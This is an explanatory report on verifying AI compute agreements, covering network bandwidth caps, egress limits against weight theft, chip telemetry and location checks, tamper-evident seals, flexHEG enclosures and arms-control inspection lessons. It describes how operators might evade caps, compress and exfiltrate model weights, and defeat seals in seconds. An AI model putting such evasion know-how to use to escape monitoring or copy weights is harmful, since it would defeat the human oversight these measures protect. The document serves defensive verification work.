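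A cap on cable bandwidth also doesn't limit radio communication. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a group of chips to join a distributed training run. They suggest putting each group inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

### How low the cap should be

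Engineers usually give network speeds in bits, and a byte is eight bits. Scher and Thiergart propose an illustrative cap of one megabit per second, or 125 KB/s, for each pod of 128 GPUs. They based it on Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model whose developers published details of its training.

Scher and Thiergart start with the ordinary training method, in which each pod has to send and receive about 131 GB/s. Running a trained model needs at most about 85 KB/s, or 1.5 million times less. But an operator trying to evade a cap would choose a training method that communicates less. Based on published research, they assume that this operator could make each exchange 100 times smaller and exchange data 100 times less often. Training would then need only about 13 MB/s, which is still about 150 times more than running the model needs. A cap of 125 KB/s would leave enough bandwidth to run the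 model but slow this more efficient training by a factor of about 100.

They also check a method that puts different layers of one model on different pods. Even with a generous allowance for compression, such a run would process about 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training. They call the whole calculation rough and note that it doesn't account for training methods not yet invented. At this cap, loading the Llama model would take about 75 days, so the operator would need a high-speed window perhaps once every 48 hours.

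Lucid Computing proposes a cap a thousand times higher, 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) for a pod of 72 GPUs. It wants the cap not to affect honest operators, even those whose customers send many images, which it thinks could require up to 60 MB/s. Two other restrictions are meant to compensate for the higher cap. Each pod would have only enough memory to run a model the size of today's largest, and a router would send each incoming request to a random pod so that pods couldn't easily pass work to one another.

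Lucid estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's largest would then take at least 350 times as much GPU time. On the same chips, a three-month run would last about 87 years. Raising the cap to 10 gigabits per second would cut the estimated factor to 35. An AI research tool produced the estimate. Nobody had built the design or tried to defeat it when Lucid published it. Lucid accepts that the design gives weaker assurance about models smaller than today's largest and about entirely new training methods.

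Operators would also lose some convenience, because a pod in Lucid's design can't search the web or run other tools itself. The model would send out a request, a separate machine would carry it out, and the result would come back through the router as a new question. Lucid thinks companies could manage this with modest changes to how they serve models, though it would disrupt research and debugging.

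An agreement based on network equipment is also easy to leave. Scher and Thiergart see this as both a benefit and a weakness. The parties could raise the cap quickly if large training runs became safe, but a government that changed its mind could raise it just as quickly.

### Egress caps and stolen weights

A cap on data leaving a building can also protect a model's weights from theft. An answer to a customer is tiny compared with the weights, so a cap might leave room for answers while making the model slow to copy. Scher and Thiergart credit the idea to Greenblatt.

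Take the 671-billion-parameter model again, and suppose that a thief can send its weights out at 1 MB/s:

> 1,342,000 MB ÷ 1 MB/s = 1,342,000 seconds ≈ 15.5 days

The company would have about two weeks to notice. The three proposed interconnect caps would give very different amounts of time if somebody used one capped link to copy this model:

| Proposed cap | Speed | Time to copy 1.342 TB |
|---|---|---|
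| Scher and Thiergart | 125 KB/s | 124 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB/s | 15.5 days |
| Lucid Computing | 125 MB/s | 3 hours |

None of the three is meant to prevent theft, and the last would do little to stop it, because a thief has to copy the weights only once. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ten-hour delay may be enough to discourage training, because training requires copies of the model to exchange data repeatedly.

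Compression weakens the protection further. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary research suggesting that an attacker could probably shrink the weights to about one bit per parameter if they could retrain the model afterwards. The 15.5 days would then fall to about 23 hours.

A large service also has to send out much more than 1 MB/s. The 100,000-GPU data centre in the network tap example would send about 40 GB/s, most of it formatting around individual words. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the weights in 34 seconds. Without the formatting, at two bytes per token, the data centre would need about 400 MB/s, and the theft would take just under an hour. Customers would notice if their answers stopped, so a real thief would have to go more slowly. But the busier the service, the less a cap can achieve unless somebody also watches for unusual traffic.

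In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the computers that hold its model weights. It introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, among more than 100 security measures. The controls limit the rate of outgoing traffic, and security systems can block the traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests that someone is stealing weights. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to copy a model before being detected, but it did not say that they already were.

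Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a security standard that covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and some insiders, but not by state hackers who target the company specifically or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. An employee who needs the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, and described the bandwidth controls as a step in that direction.

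For this work, Anthropic also had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. An auditor could ask for the resulting list of routes, which might be more useful than the cap. A route missing from the list may have no cap.

In this case the operator measures its own cap. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had reviewed its initial design for these security measures and suggested important improvements, but it gave no figure for the cap. A design review can't establish how fast data can leave. An auditor could check that by sending a harmless file through the link and timing its arrival on a machine outside. Under a 1 MB/s cap, a 600 MB file should take ten minutes, so if it arrives in one minute, the cap isn't working. The file would have to be compressed, and the test would have to use several connections at once because some limiters cap each connection separately.

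### Limits built into the chip

Manufacturers can also build a limit into the chip or its software. In 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that ran slower when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its driver that removed the limit from the first of these cards. An auditor relying on such a limit would therefore need to know which driver and firmware each chip was running, as well as its model.

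Current AI chips also don't measure their own use very reliably. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that even an advanced GPU such as Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log of how its owner uses it. Somebody with enough control over the server can reset, forge or suppress the chip's activity counters. The manufacturer keeps the firmware's source code secret, so an auditor can't easily examine how the chip produces its readings.

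A limit that people can't easily remove would have to be part of the hardware. The pods that O'Gara and colleagues discuss could work this way if manufacturers built chips to communicate quickly only within a fixed group. Scher and Thiergart propose a more adjustable limit, in which a secure processor beside each AI chip would control which other chips it could exchange data with. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. The processor would be in the operator's building, but the operator couldn't control it as long as its casing resisted tampering.

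### Checking where a chip is

Some hardware limits concern location, such as a rule that a chip must stay in the country its buyer declared. Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which servers in known places send the chip a message and time its reply, which the chip signs with a private key.

The time a chip takes to reply to a server puts an upper limit on the distance between them. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A late reply is ambiguous, since a busy network also causes delays. Using several servers in different directions can narrow down the area, but not to a particular building. This protects the operator's privacy and is often enough for export rules, but not for an auditor who needs to know whether server 17 is still in the room with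 the other 45.

This measurement is stronger than a location reported by the operator because the auditor can own the servers and the clocks. Scher and Thiergart warn that, as with other attestation, the weak point is the chip's private key. They expect reliable checks to need chips that better resist tampering. Until then, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

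*New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, recommends response times over satellite positioning and ordinary network location, which are easier to fake. It mentions that US export rules at the time suggested data-centre operators could use response times to demonstrate compliance. As described there, the check was an optional way to comply, not a requirement to install anything. Export rules for AI chips change often, so an auditor would have to confirm which checks the current rules accept.

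A location check over the internet also doesn't work on an air-gapped chip, because the chip can't receive the message. For an air-gapped room, the auditor would have to rely on visits and on-site records.

### Timing and memory tests

Monfared and colleagues try to measure how busy a GPU is without trusting the chip or its server. The auditor's computer sends a new puzzle, then checks both the answer and how long it took. Some puzzles keep many parts of the chip busy at once, some require a long series of calculations in strict order, and some require multiplying large tables of numbers, which is also most of what AI models do.

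If a GPU that solves a puzzle in two seconds when idle averages three seconds over an hour, something else is probably using the chip. The test could help check an operator's claim to have left a group of spare GPUs idle. It doesn't identify the other work, and the auditor learns nothing between puzzles. The puzzles also use considerable power and take GPU time that could have gone to customers. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indicators of use, not as proof against a determined cheat.

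Here the auditor chooses the puzzles and times the answers, while the operator still controls the machine that answers. This puts the auditor in a better position than reading the chip's own counters would. Scher and Thiergart are doubtful about inferring what chips are doing from their power consumption. They expect this to be difficult against a state that is trying to hide its work, though easier if the auditor could briefly see the code and learn what each type of work looks like.

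In a memory-wipe test, the auditor fills a chip's memory with random data, then asks for a hash of all of it combined with a fresh random number. An 80 GB GPU that kept 10 GB for a hidden model would have no room for 10 GB of the auditor's data. The operator might store the missing data elsewhere and fetch it when asked, so the auditor also has to time the response, as in the optional memory check that MIRI pairs with network taps. Monfared and colleagues propose a timing test for whether data is in the GPU's own memory.

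A wipe could set back a hidden training run by erasing its progress, unless the operator had saved a copy. It would also erase the approved model, which the operator would have to reload. At 1 MB/s, filling one 80 GB GPU with random data would take about 22 hours, and reloading the 671-billion-parameter model would take another 15.5 days. The auditor would therefore have to schedule wipes for when the link is open for loading, and the cap doesn't restrict training during those periods.

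## Using seals, enclosures and cameras to reveal tampering

Traffic meters, network taps and chips that sign their measurements sit in the operator's building, where someone could tamper with them. An auditor who visits once a month needs to know whether anyone opened or swapped a device between visits. Seals, protective enclosures and cameras can provide some evidence of this. Seals are usually the cheapest, but research on how well they reveal tampering is discouraging.

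### Resisting, revealing and responding

A tamper-resistant device is hard to get into. A tamper-evident device may be easy to open, but opening it leaves a mark that an inspector can find. A tamper-responsive device detects an intrusion and reacts, usually by erasing its secret keys.

Suppose the auditor installs a meter on the line that connects the 46 servers to the model's API. A thick steel case would delay a technician who wanted to alter the meter, but if the technician succeeded, the auditor might never find out. A thin case with a numbered seal wouldn't delay anyone, but the auditor should see the damage at the next visit. If the meter erased its signing key when somebody opened it, its readings would stop carrying valid signatures, and the auditor could notice remotely the same day. However, a hard knock might also erase the key, causing a false alarm and leaving the line unverified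 until the auditor could come back.

The usual yardstick for such protection is a US government standard, FIPS 140, for cryptographic modules, the components that hold keys and use them. A summary of the current version by the testing company atsec (2019) gives these physical requirements:

| Level | Physical protection | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None in particular |
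| 2 | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | Evident |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating; module reacts if someone opens a cover or door | Resistant and responsive |
| 4 | Module reacts to intrusion through any part of its envelope, and protects itself against abnormal voltage and temperature | Responsive on all sides |

Accredited laboratories test the cryptographic modules, so a certificate is better evidence than the manufacturer's own claims. But the certificate covers only the module, which may be one chip on a circuit board, and the rest of the server may have no protection. The standard, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), states that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

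The right level depends on who can get at the module. A draft of the standard (NIST, 2009) described Level 4 modules as useful in places with no physical protection. If the auditor suspects the operator, the operator's server room is such a place, because the operator has the keys. The auditor should also check which version of the standard a certificate refers to. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled all certificates under the previous version to move to a historical list in September 2026. Agencies may still use those modules in existing systems, so an old certificate isn't a sign of a fault.

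### The routine behind a seal

A seal is a tamper-evident device for a door, case or cable. It doesn't keep anyone out. An intact seal supports the claim that nobody has opened the case since the auditor closed it, but only if the original seal is hard to reattach and hard to copy convincingly.

Most of the effort in using seals goes into the routine around them. *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011) lists eight conditions and argues that seals will probably fail if any one is missing. For the 46 servers, the conditions would be roughly as follows.

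The auditor buys seals from a manufacturer that never repeats a serial number, and keeps the unused ones locked up away from the operator's building. The auditor places each seal so that nobody can open the case without removing it, and the seal stays on whenever somebody might have access. The auditor records which number is on which server and stores the record where the operator can't edit it. At each visit, an inspector compares the numbers with the record and examines every seal for damage. The inspector needs training on that type of seal, since the signs of tampering can be subtle and ordinary wear can resemble them. Somebody then has to act on what the inspector reports.

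Suppose an auditor finds the seal on a server cut, and the operator says the server was opened because a power supply failed on the ninth. An ordinary seal doesn't record when it was cut, so the auditor can't confirm the date. The server's hardware therefore counts as unverified from the previous inspection until the auditor has looked inside and fitted a new seal. The two sides should agree on this rule in advance, and the operator should also agree to call the auditor before any repair that isn't urgent.

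A broken seal doesn't prove cheating either. Appel points out that someone could cut the seals on voting machines, without touching the machines themselves, just to cast doubt on an election. An employee with a grudge could likewise break seals at an AI company to make it look as if the company had cheated.

### The Los Alamos and Argonne tests

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that spent some 15 years trying to defeat seals, meaning to get past them without the normal inspection noticing. In the 1990s, Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* reported on 94 types. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covered 198, and *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) analysed 244 in detail. The samples probably overlap, so the counts should not be added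 together.

| Study | Types of seal | Attacks | Types defeated | Time for one practised person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Garcia | 94 | 132 | All | 3 seconds to 125 minutes, average 4.3 minutes |
| Johnston and colleagues | 198, plus new results on earlier ones | 289 | All | "Quickly" |
| Johnston | 244 | 393 | All | Average 1.4 minutes, median 43 seconds (fastest attack on each type) |

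The team used only simple tools and materials, even against seals for nuclear applications. In the 2006 results, each extra dollar in a seal's price added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it, and expensive electronic seals did little better than cheap mechanical ones.

Only about 55 of the 393 attacks faced an inspector who might have caught them. The team ran rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals for 7 per cent of the attacks, and informal tests for another 7 per cent. For 52 per cent, the users accepted that the attack would work after a demonstration or a briefing. The remaining 34 per cent had no user to ask, so the team relied on its own judgement. The results are still good evidence that seals are weak in general, but they give less support to the claim about every single type. The attack times also assume a practised person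 working undisturbed.

Johnston thought that 60 per cent of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, and that another 27 per cent had feasible ones that were harder or more expensive. The simple countermeasures more often changed how people install and inspect the seal than the seal itself. He wanted inspectors to practise on samples of attacked seals so they would know what to look for. According to Johnston and colleagues, users almost never made even the simple changes.

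Johnston also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal. An ordinary seal has to preserve the sign of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives an intruder time to hide it. An anti-evidence seal stores information that indicates nobody has tampered, and erases it as soon as somebody does. The inspector checks whether the information is still there, so an intruder has no damage to hide. The team built nearly two dozen prototypes, some mechanical and some electronic. Johnston does not report any attempt by outsiders to defeat them, although his own work suggests they need that test.

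The Vulnerability Assessment Team at Argonne National Laboratory continued this work, demonstrating how to defeat widely used seals, helping users choose seals and writing a training course for the Department of Defense. In *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (2006), Johnston maintains that there is no best seal, that every seal can be defeated, and that manufacturers and users greatly overestimate how hard theirs are to defeat.

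*Design Vulnerability Assessments* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) describes VOID-3, an adhesive seal developed for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. People who specialise in defeating seals joined the project at the design stage, when problems are easier to fix, though this made the seal slower and more expensive to develop. In the United States, containers of special nuclear material, such as plutonium, must carry a seal. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has written software that uses test data to help managers choose one. It takes account of the container, the other security around it and the storage conditions, since some seals have to last for years in harsh places while others are kept in mild conditions and replaced often.

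### Seals on New Jersey's voting machines

The Los Alamos tests concern seals that somebody is at least supposed to inspect. Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, studied what happened when New Jersey election officials relied on seals to show that nobody had replaced the software in their voting machines. He was an expert witness in a lawsuit against the state over the machines, so he wasn't a neutral observer, but he gave much of his evidence in front of a judge and the state's lawyers.

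In a sample of 50 results forms from the February 2008 primary, poll workers had written down a seal number on only half. That November, Appel's team watched the polls close in five precincts. In about half of them, the workers didn't know what to do with the seals, and in two they left the seals on the floor. No county official refused to certify an election because of missing seal numbers. The quality of the seals hardly mattered, since nobody would have noticed a wrong one.

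The state responded by changing the seals. Appel counts six arrangements up to 2010, some of which were only proposed or announced. He had relatively little practice with most of these seals, but he removed and replaced a full set in the courtroom in under 45 minutes. The judge wrote that "to the court's untrained eye" most of them looked unaltered.

The next proposal had six kinds of seal in nine places on each machine. Johnston testified that this would make security worse, because inspectors can't give proper attention to so many seals, and that he had never seen more than three on a system, even in nuclear safeguards. When the state's director of elections demonstrated one of the new seals, he spoiled nine in a row before getting a usable one. The ones he applied had gaps that an inspector might have mistaken for tampering. Nine seals on each of the 46 servers would come to 414, and inspecting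 them at two minutes each would take almost 14 hours.

In February 2010 the judge ordered the state to write a procedure for using seals, including training and records, by July. The state missed the deadline, and the version it submitted in September didn't specify any seals. The Argonne team had meanwhile shown that somebody could make the machines miscount without disturbing any sealed part. The equivalent mistake with a server would be to seal the case but leave a network port open.

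Appel thinks seals can still work on a container designed for sealing, for a limited time, against people with limited access, where the staff have good reason to report anything odd. An auditor can fairly easily choose a suitable container and limit how long the seal has to last. The conditions on access and reporting are a problem when the operator is the suspect, because its staff are in the building all day and may lose their jobs for reporting a broken seal. The auditor's own people would therefore have to inspect the seals.

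Outsiders who rely on the result may want to check it too. Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011), a blog post by Appel, argues that political parties and the public should be able to learn how to spot tampering with the particular seals in use. Appel knew of no one who had tried this. An agreement between rival governments would raise the same difficulty, since each would want to know why it should trust an intact seal.

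### Cameras as evidence

Camera footage can show when a seal was broken. If the seal on server 17 is broken, the auditor can find the footage of somebody opening the case and check whether the person replaced a power supply or added something. Checking the seals first helps the auditor choose which footage to watch. Four cameras running throughout March would record 2,976 hours, which would take one person 372 eight-hour days to view at normal speed.

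Footage is weaker evidence of what happened inside the case. The technician's back may block the view, and two network cards can look identical on video. But a camera can show that nobody approached a rack, which is often what the auditor wants to know.

The operator controls the camera's surroundings, including its power and lighting and often the cable that carries the pictures. The camera therefore needs its own seal or responsive enclosure, and it should sign its pictures with a key the operator doesn't have. As with a network tap, gaps in the footage count as unverified time. The operator may object that the footage shows confidential equipment or staff at work. As a compromise, the operator can keep the recordings but commit to each hour of footage as it ends, so the auditor can later ask for the hour when the seal broke.

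Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nuclear inspectors at the IAEA combine remote surveillance with accounts of nuclear material, site visits, environmental samples and satellite images. Aarne's proposal for a whole data centre likewise combines cameras with access records and attestation.

### Enclosures that generate their own key

Tamper-responsive devices have traditionally needed a battery, because a device without power can't detect an intruder or erase its secrets. Another design doesn't need one, because it stores its secrets only in encrypted form and derives the key from the enclosure. The cover contains a fine pattern of electrical conductors, and small manufacturing variations make every cover slightly different. When the device starts, it measures the conductors' electrical properties and calculates the key from them. If somebody has damaged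 the cover, the measurements produce the wrong key and the secrets stay unreadable. Engineers call an object that works like this a physical unclonable function, or PUF.

The main difficulty is detecting tampering without locking the device when the weather changes. Suppose a simplified device takes four measurements, 103, 97, 110 and 92, and rounds each to the nearest ten to get the key 100-100-110-90. On a warm day every reading rises by 1, and the key stays the same. If somebody drills through the cover and the third reading jumps to 121, the key becomes 100-100-120-90 and the device can't decrypt anything. But a smaller hole that moved the reading only to 112 wouldn't change the key. Finer rounding would detect the smaller hole, but then a change in the weather might lock the device. Real designs take many more measurements and use error correction, but they have the same trade-off.

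The cover is attractive to an auditor because it acts as both a seal and an alarm. If the auditor's meter still signs its readings after a restart, its cover is probably intact. An AI server is harder to enclose this way because it is much bigger than a meter and needs openings for cooling, power and cables. PUFs could also help identify individual chips, though research cited by Ansari found that their security and feasibility for this need more work.

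### A checking processor beside each AI chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes enclosing the AI chips themselves, in a system called flexHEG. A Guarantee Processor would check what the AI chip does against agreed rules, and a Secure Enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from physical tampering. A company could then prove, for example, how much computation it had used to train a model, without revealing the model. The rules could change later, but only with the approval of parties named in advance.

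In the strongest version, data going to and from the AI chip would pass through the Guarantee Processor, so nobody would have to trust the chip's reports about its work. The processor would also be well placed to enforce an interconnect limit, which currently depends on separate equipment that somebody can unplug. However, as Ansari observes, everything would then depend on one processor, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. An alternative design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, which removes the single point of failure but also the single boundary that an enclosure could protect.

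Petrie and Aarne consider four ways to add flexHEG, and the faster ones are less secure. Software and firmware changes would be quickest, but they rely on whatever protection the chip already has. A separate device fitted to existing chips would be the next quickest, though an attacker might find it easier to disconnect. Building the processor into new chips would be the most secure option and the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in leading AI work. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Their target was large-scale deployment by 2027, to catch the current wave of data-centre construction.

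Existing work is much more modest. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. In April 2026 Ansari classed flexHEG as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. He quotes its designers as confident that some variant is feasible, though early versions "may need to compromise on security". Nvidia's H100 already has signed firmware and attestation, but a RAND report he cites found that these features don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Baker and colleagues conclude that chips without good enough security may have to be replaced before any verification scheme can rely on them.

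### Whether the hardware inside is genuine

Even a perfect seal can't reveal a hidden radio or altered chip that was already in the server when the auditor closed the case. For this reason, Apple photographs its servers' components before sealing them, and an auditor would need an equivalent check.

Circuit boards are easier to inspect than the chips on them. An inspector can compare a board with photographs of a known good one and with the manufacturer's parts list, and can use X-rays to look for components hidden under others. These checks should catch an added radio or network chip, but they won't reveal a chip that has the right markings and the wrong circuits inside. To detect that, a laboratory has to open the package and image the circuits layer by layer. This normally destroys the chip, so the auditor can examine only a sample.

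A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited in Cankaya and colleagues' paper on network taps, found that no single inspection technique is sufficient against a capable adversary. Combining several helps, but each added method needs a trustworthy reference for comparison. If the manufacturer's reference design already contains the malicious circuit, a chip that matches it will pass inspection.

Scher and Thiergart would have international inspectors first check the chip design for hidden flaws, repeat tests during development, and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips matched the design. Inspectors and cameras in the factories would watch for unauthorised production. Scher and Thiergart think factory monitoring could be ready in under a year. The small number of factories helps. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023.

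Random sampling is better at catching tampering that affects every chip than tampering with a single server. Ansari thinks even a state couldn't realistically alter thousands of finished chips one at a time, and that the greater danger is a backdoor added during design or manufacture, which would spread to a whole production run. If every chip has the backdoor, examining one is enough, provided the laboratory recognises it. But if the operator has altered one server out of 46 and the auditor takes apart five chosen at random, the chance that the altered one is among them is 11 per cent.

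### Tamper evidence or a permanent guard

Ansari argues that tamper-proof hardware is the wrong goal. He divides potential attackers into commercial companies, well-funded groups such as criminal organisations, and states. Against the first two, protection has to make cheating more expensive than complying. No casing will keep out a state that owns the chips and has a specialised laboratory, so the aim there is to make an attack leave evidence that inspectors can find later. He compares this to nuclear inspections, where a country can always break the rules but can't easily do so in secret.

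Petrie and Aarne largely agree. For checking what chips have done, they think it is enough that nobody could tamper with many of them undetected. They make an exception for promises about the future, because a government that openly leaves an agreement won't care about broken seals. The enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently to hold that government to its promise.

This argument is good for large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but much weaker for isolation, where one altered server or new cable makes the claim false. It also assumes that tampering leaves evidence, and the Los Alamos results give reason to doubt this for ordinary seals. Evidence may also be found too late. If somebody breaks a seal the day after a monthly visit, the auditor may not learn of it for four weeks. A thief limited to 1 MB/s could copy the 671-billion-parameter model in the earlier example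 in little more than two weeks.

The guards in MIRI's plan for network taps would help with the delay, because a guard can stop a technician at the door before any tampering. But guards are expensive. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time guards before holidays, and guards who could be bribed or threatened would have to work in pairs. Ansari notes that even periodic inspections are labour-intensive. Guards hired by the operator would add little, so the auditor or a third party would have to employ them.

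Guards are probably worth paying for when the operator may be dishonest and a single breach would matter, especially around the taps and doors. They would be a waste of money if the operator were only careless. Appel describes a simple strap that reminds a nurse not to open a bin of used syringes. A numbered seal over each unused network port would do a similar job in the room with the 46 servers. A technician in a hurry would have to break the seal before plugging in a cable, and would have no reason to hide the broken pieces.

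## Planning inspections with lessons from arms control

Governments that distrust each other have inspected each other's weapons sites for decades, and most plans for verifying AI agreements borrow from that experience. Much of it also applies to smaller inspections, such as the audit of the 46 servers. Both a treaty inspector and an auditor have to check a claim inside a building that someone else owns and guards, without learning the owner's legitimate secrets.

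### Four treaty regimes

Weapons treaties usually start with declarations, in which each government lists what it has and where. Inspectors check the lists on routine visits, and may be able to go elsewhere at short notice if they suspect a list is incomplete. At some sites they stay permanently or leave instruments behind. Rules for managed access let the host hide secrets unrelated to the treaty.

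In 2024, IAEA safeguards, which check that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, applied to 190 states, and the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. In 2023, its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Few verification activities use the agency's short-notice powers. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 "complementary accesses" among that year's 3,011 activities. These give inspectors entry to a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two hours. Such visits can deter cheating even though they are rare, because the host doesn't know where or when they will happen.

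The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 added continuous monitoring of factories. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but a Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one. The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live near the factory and check any vehicle leaving it that was big enough to carry the banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and the arrangement could last for 13 years. Each side could also make short-notice visits to other sites, starting at 20 a year and falling to 10 by the end.

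The inspectors at the factory gate needed to see only what came out, not the production line. A network tap on a room's only outgoing cable works on the same principle. Both checks can be bypassed if there is another way out.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia unilaterally halts US inspections of its nukes under New START treaty*. The two sides also told each other whenever they put a missile or bomber into service or took one out. These notifications averaged five or six a day, according to the Russian International Affairs Council. During a visit, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The notifications made each visit more useful because inspectors could compare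 the missile with what the host had recently said about it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most far-reaching short-notice rule of the four. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The host may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country, and has to let them inside the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The host can then remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested such an inspection. The rule may have deterred some governments from cheating, but others may have been reluctant to make so public an accusation. An auditor who wants to be able to use surprise visits in practice should make them routine, so that requesting one doesn't imply an accusation.

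For the room with 46 servers, the declaration is the list of machines and permitted connections. The auditor could visit monthly, keep a tap running on the API line, and have the right to enter within two hours of a request a few times a year. The company could cover screens and equipment unrelated to the claim, but not the network ports.

### When the host withdraws access

All of these inspections need the host's consent, which the host can withdraw. The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START visits during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped complying with its verification provisions. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that the treaty expired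 on 5 February 2026.

The US government then had to judge Russian compliance without inspections. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* reports that the government concluded Russia probably hadn't exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024, but might have gone slightly over 1,550 warheads for part of the year. It couldn't tell because satellites can show a missile silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. An AI company would be making the same kind of offer if it cancelled its auditor's visits but promised to keep its servers isolated.

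A legal duty to admit inspectors doesn't guarantee access either. The IAEA (2025) insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In February 2026, the agency stopped all inspections there because of a military conflict. By June, it had resumed with a single routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026).

An auditor should therefore plan for inspections to be interrupted. The auditor can later check part of the missed period using instruments that kept recording and commitments it already held. The rest stays unverified, no matter who caused the interruption.

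### Information barriers

Covers and locked doors are enough to protect secrets near an inspected object, but not when the object itself is secret. Inspectors can't examine a nuclear warhead freely, for example, because they might learn how to build one. An information barrier deals with this by measuring the object, comparing the result with an agreed standard and showing only "pass" or "fail".

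The host then has to trust the device not to leak the measurements, and the inspector has to trust the same device to give a true answer. If the inspector brings it, the host may suspect that it contains a hidden recorder, and if the host supplies it, the inspector may suspect that it shows "pass" whatever it measures.

Britain and Norway tried to solve this by designing a barrier together. Their 2010 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*, describes how they tested it in June 2009 in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling a bomb and Britons playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

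The barrier had a radiation detector and a box of electronics. It showed a green light if a sealed container held the declared type of material and a red light if it didn't, then deleted the data. The designers used ordinary commercial parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module, then take the removed one away to examine. A host that had tampered with the modules would risk the inspectors picking an altered one.

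The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. They also sealed containers and rooms, mixing glitter into the adhesive so that each seal had a random pattern they could photograph and compare later. They concluded with high confidence that the object they were shown at the start had gone through the whole dismantling process.

But the inspectors couldn't confirm that the object was the declared bomb, which Norway and the United Kingdom call the initialization problem. The seals and the barrier could show that the inspectors were still following the same object, but if the host had presented a fake on the first day, they would have followed the fake. Documents about the bomb's history helped a little, but the host had supplied those too.

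The exercise also had practical problems. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. The inspectors at times outnumbered the host's staff, so some of them could take measurements unsupervised. Nobody checked the host's equipment for tampering, so the exercise tested the routine better than it tested the device. Even so, both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations.

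That confidence may have come partly from how well the teams got on. A later paper, Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), distinguishes trust, a belief about somebody's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. It warns that people who come to trust each other may mistake that trust for confidence in the process. An auditor who has visited the same friendly engineers every month for two years should probably bring a colleague who has never met them.

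In a second exercise, in December 2010, the British played the host at one of their real nuclear weapons sites and were told to put security first. The Norwegian inspectors received no building plans and weren't told how the containers were made, so they couldn't work out how somebody might remove material or whether the seals and detector would work. They left with an incomplete picture of the building and of what happened there.

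The two governments concluded that improvised visits are unlikely to be worth much, because a cautious host will restrict them heavily. An inspection can still be a surprise if the parties agree on the procedures long in advance and keep only the date secret. For the server room, the auditor and the company would agree in January which cupboards the auditor may open and what the company may cover. The auditor could then arrive unannounced in June without negotiating at the door.

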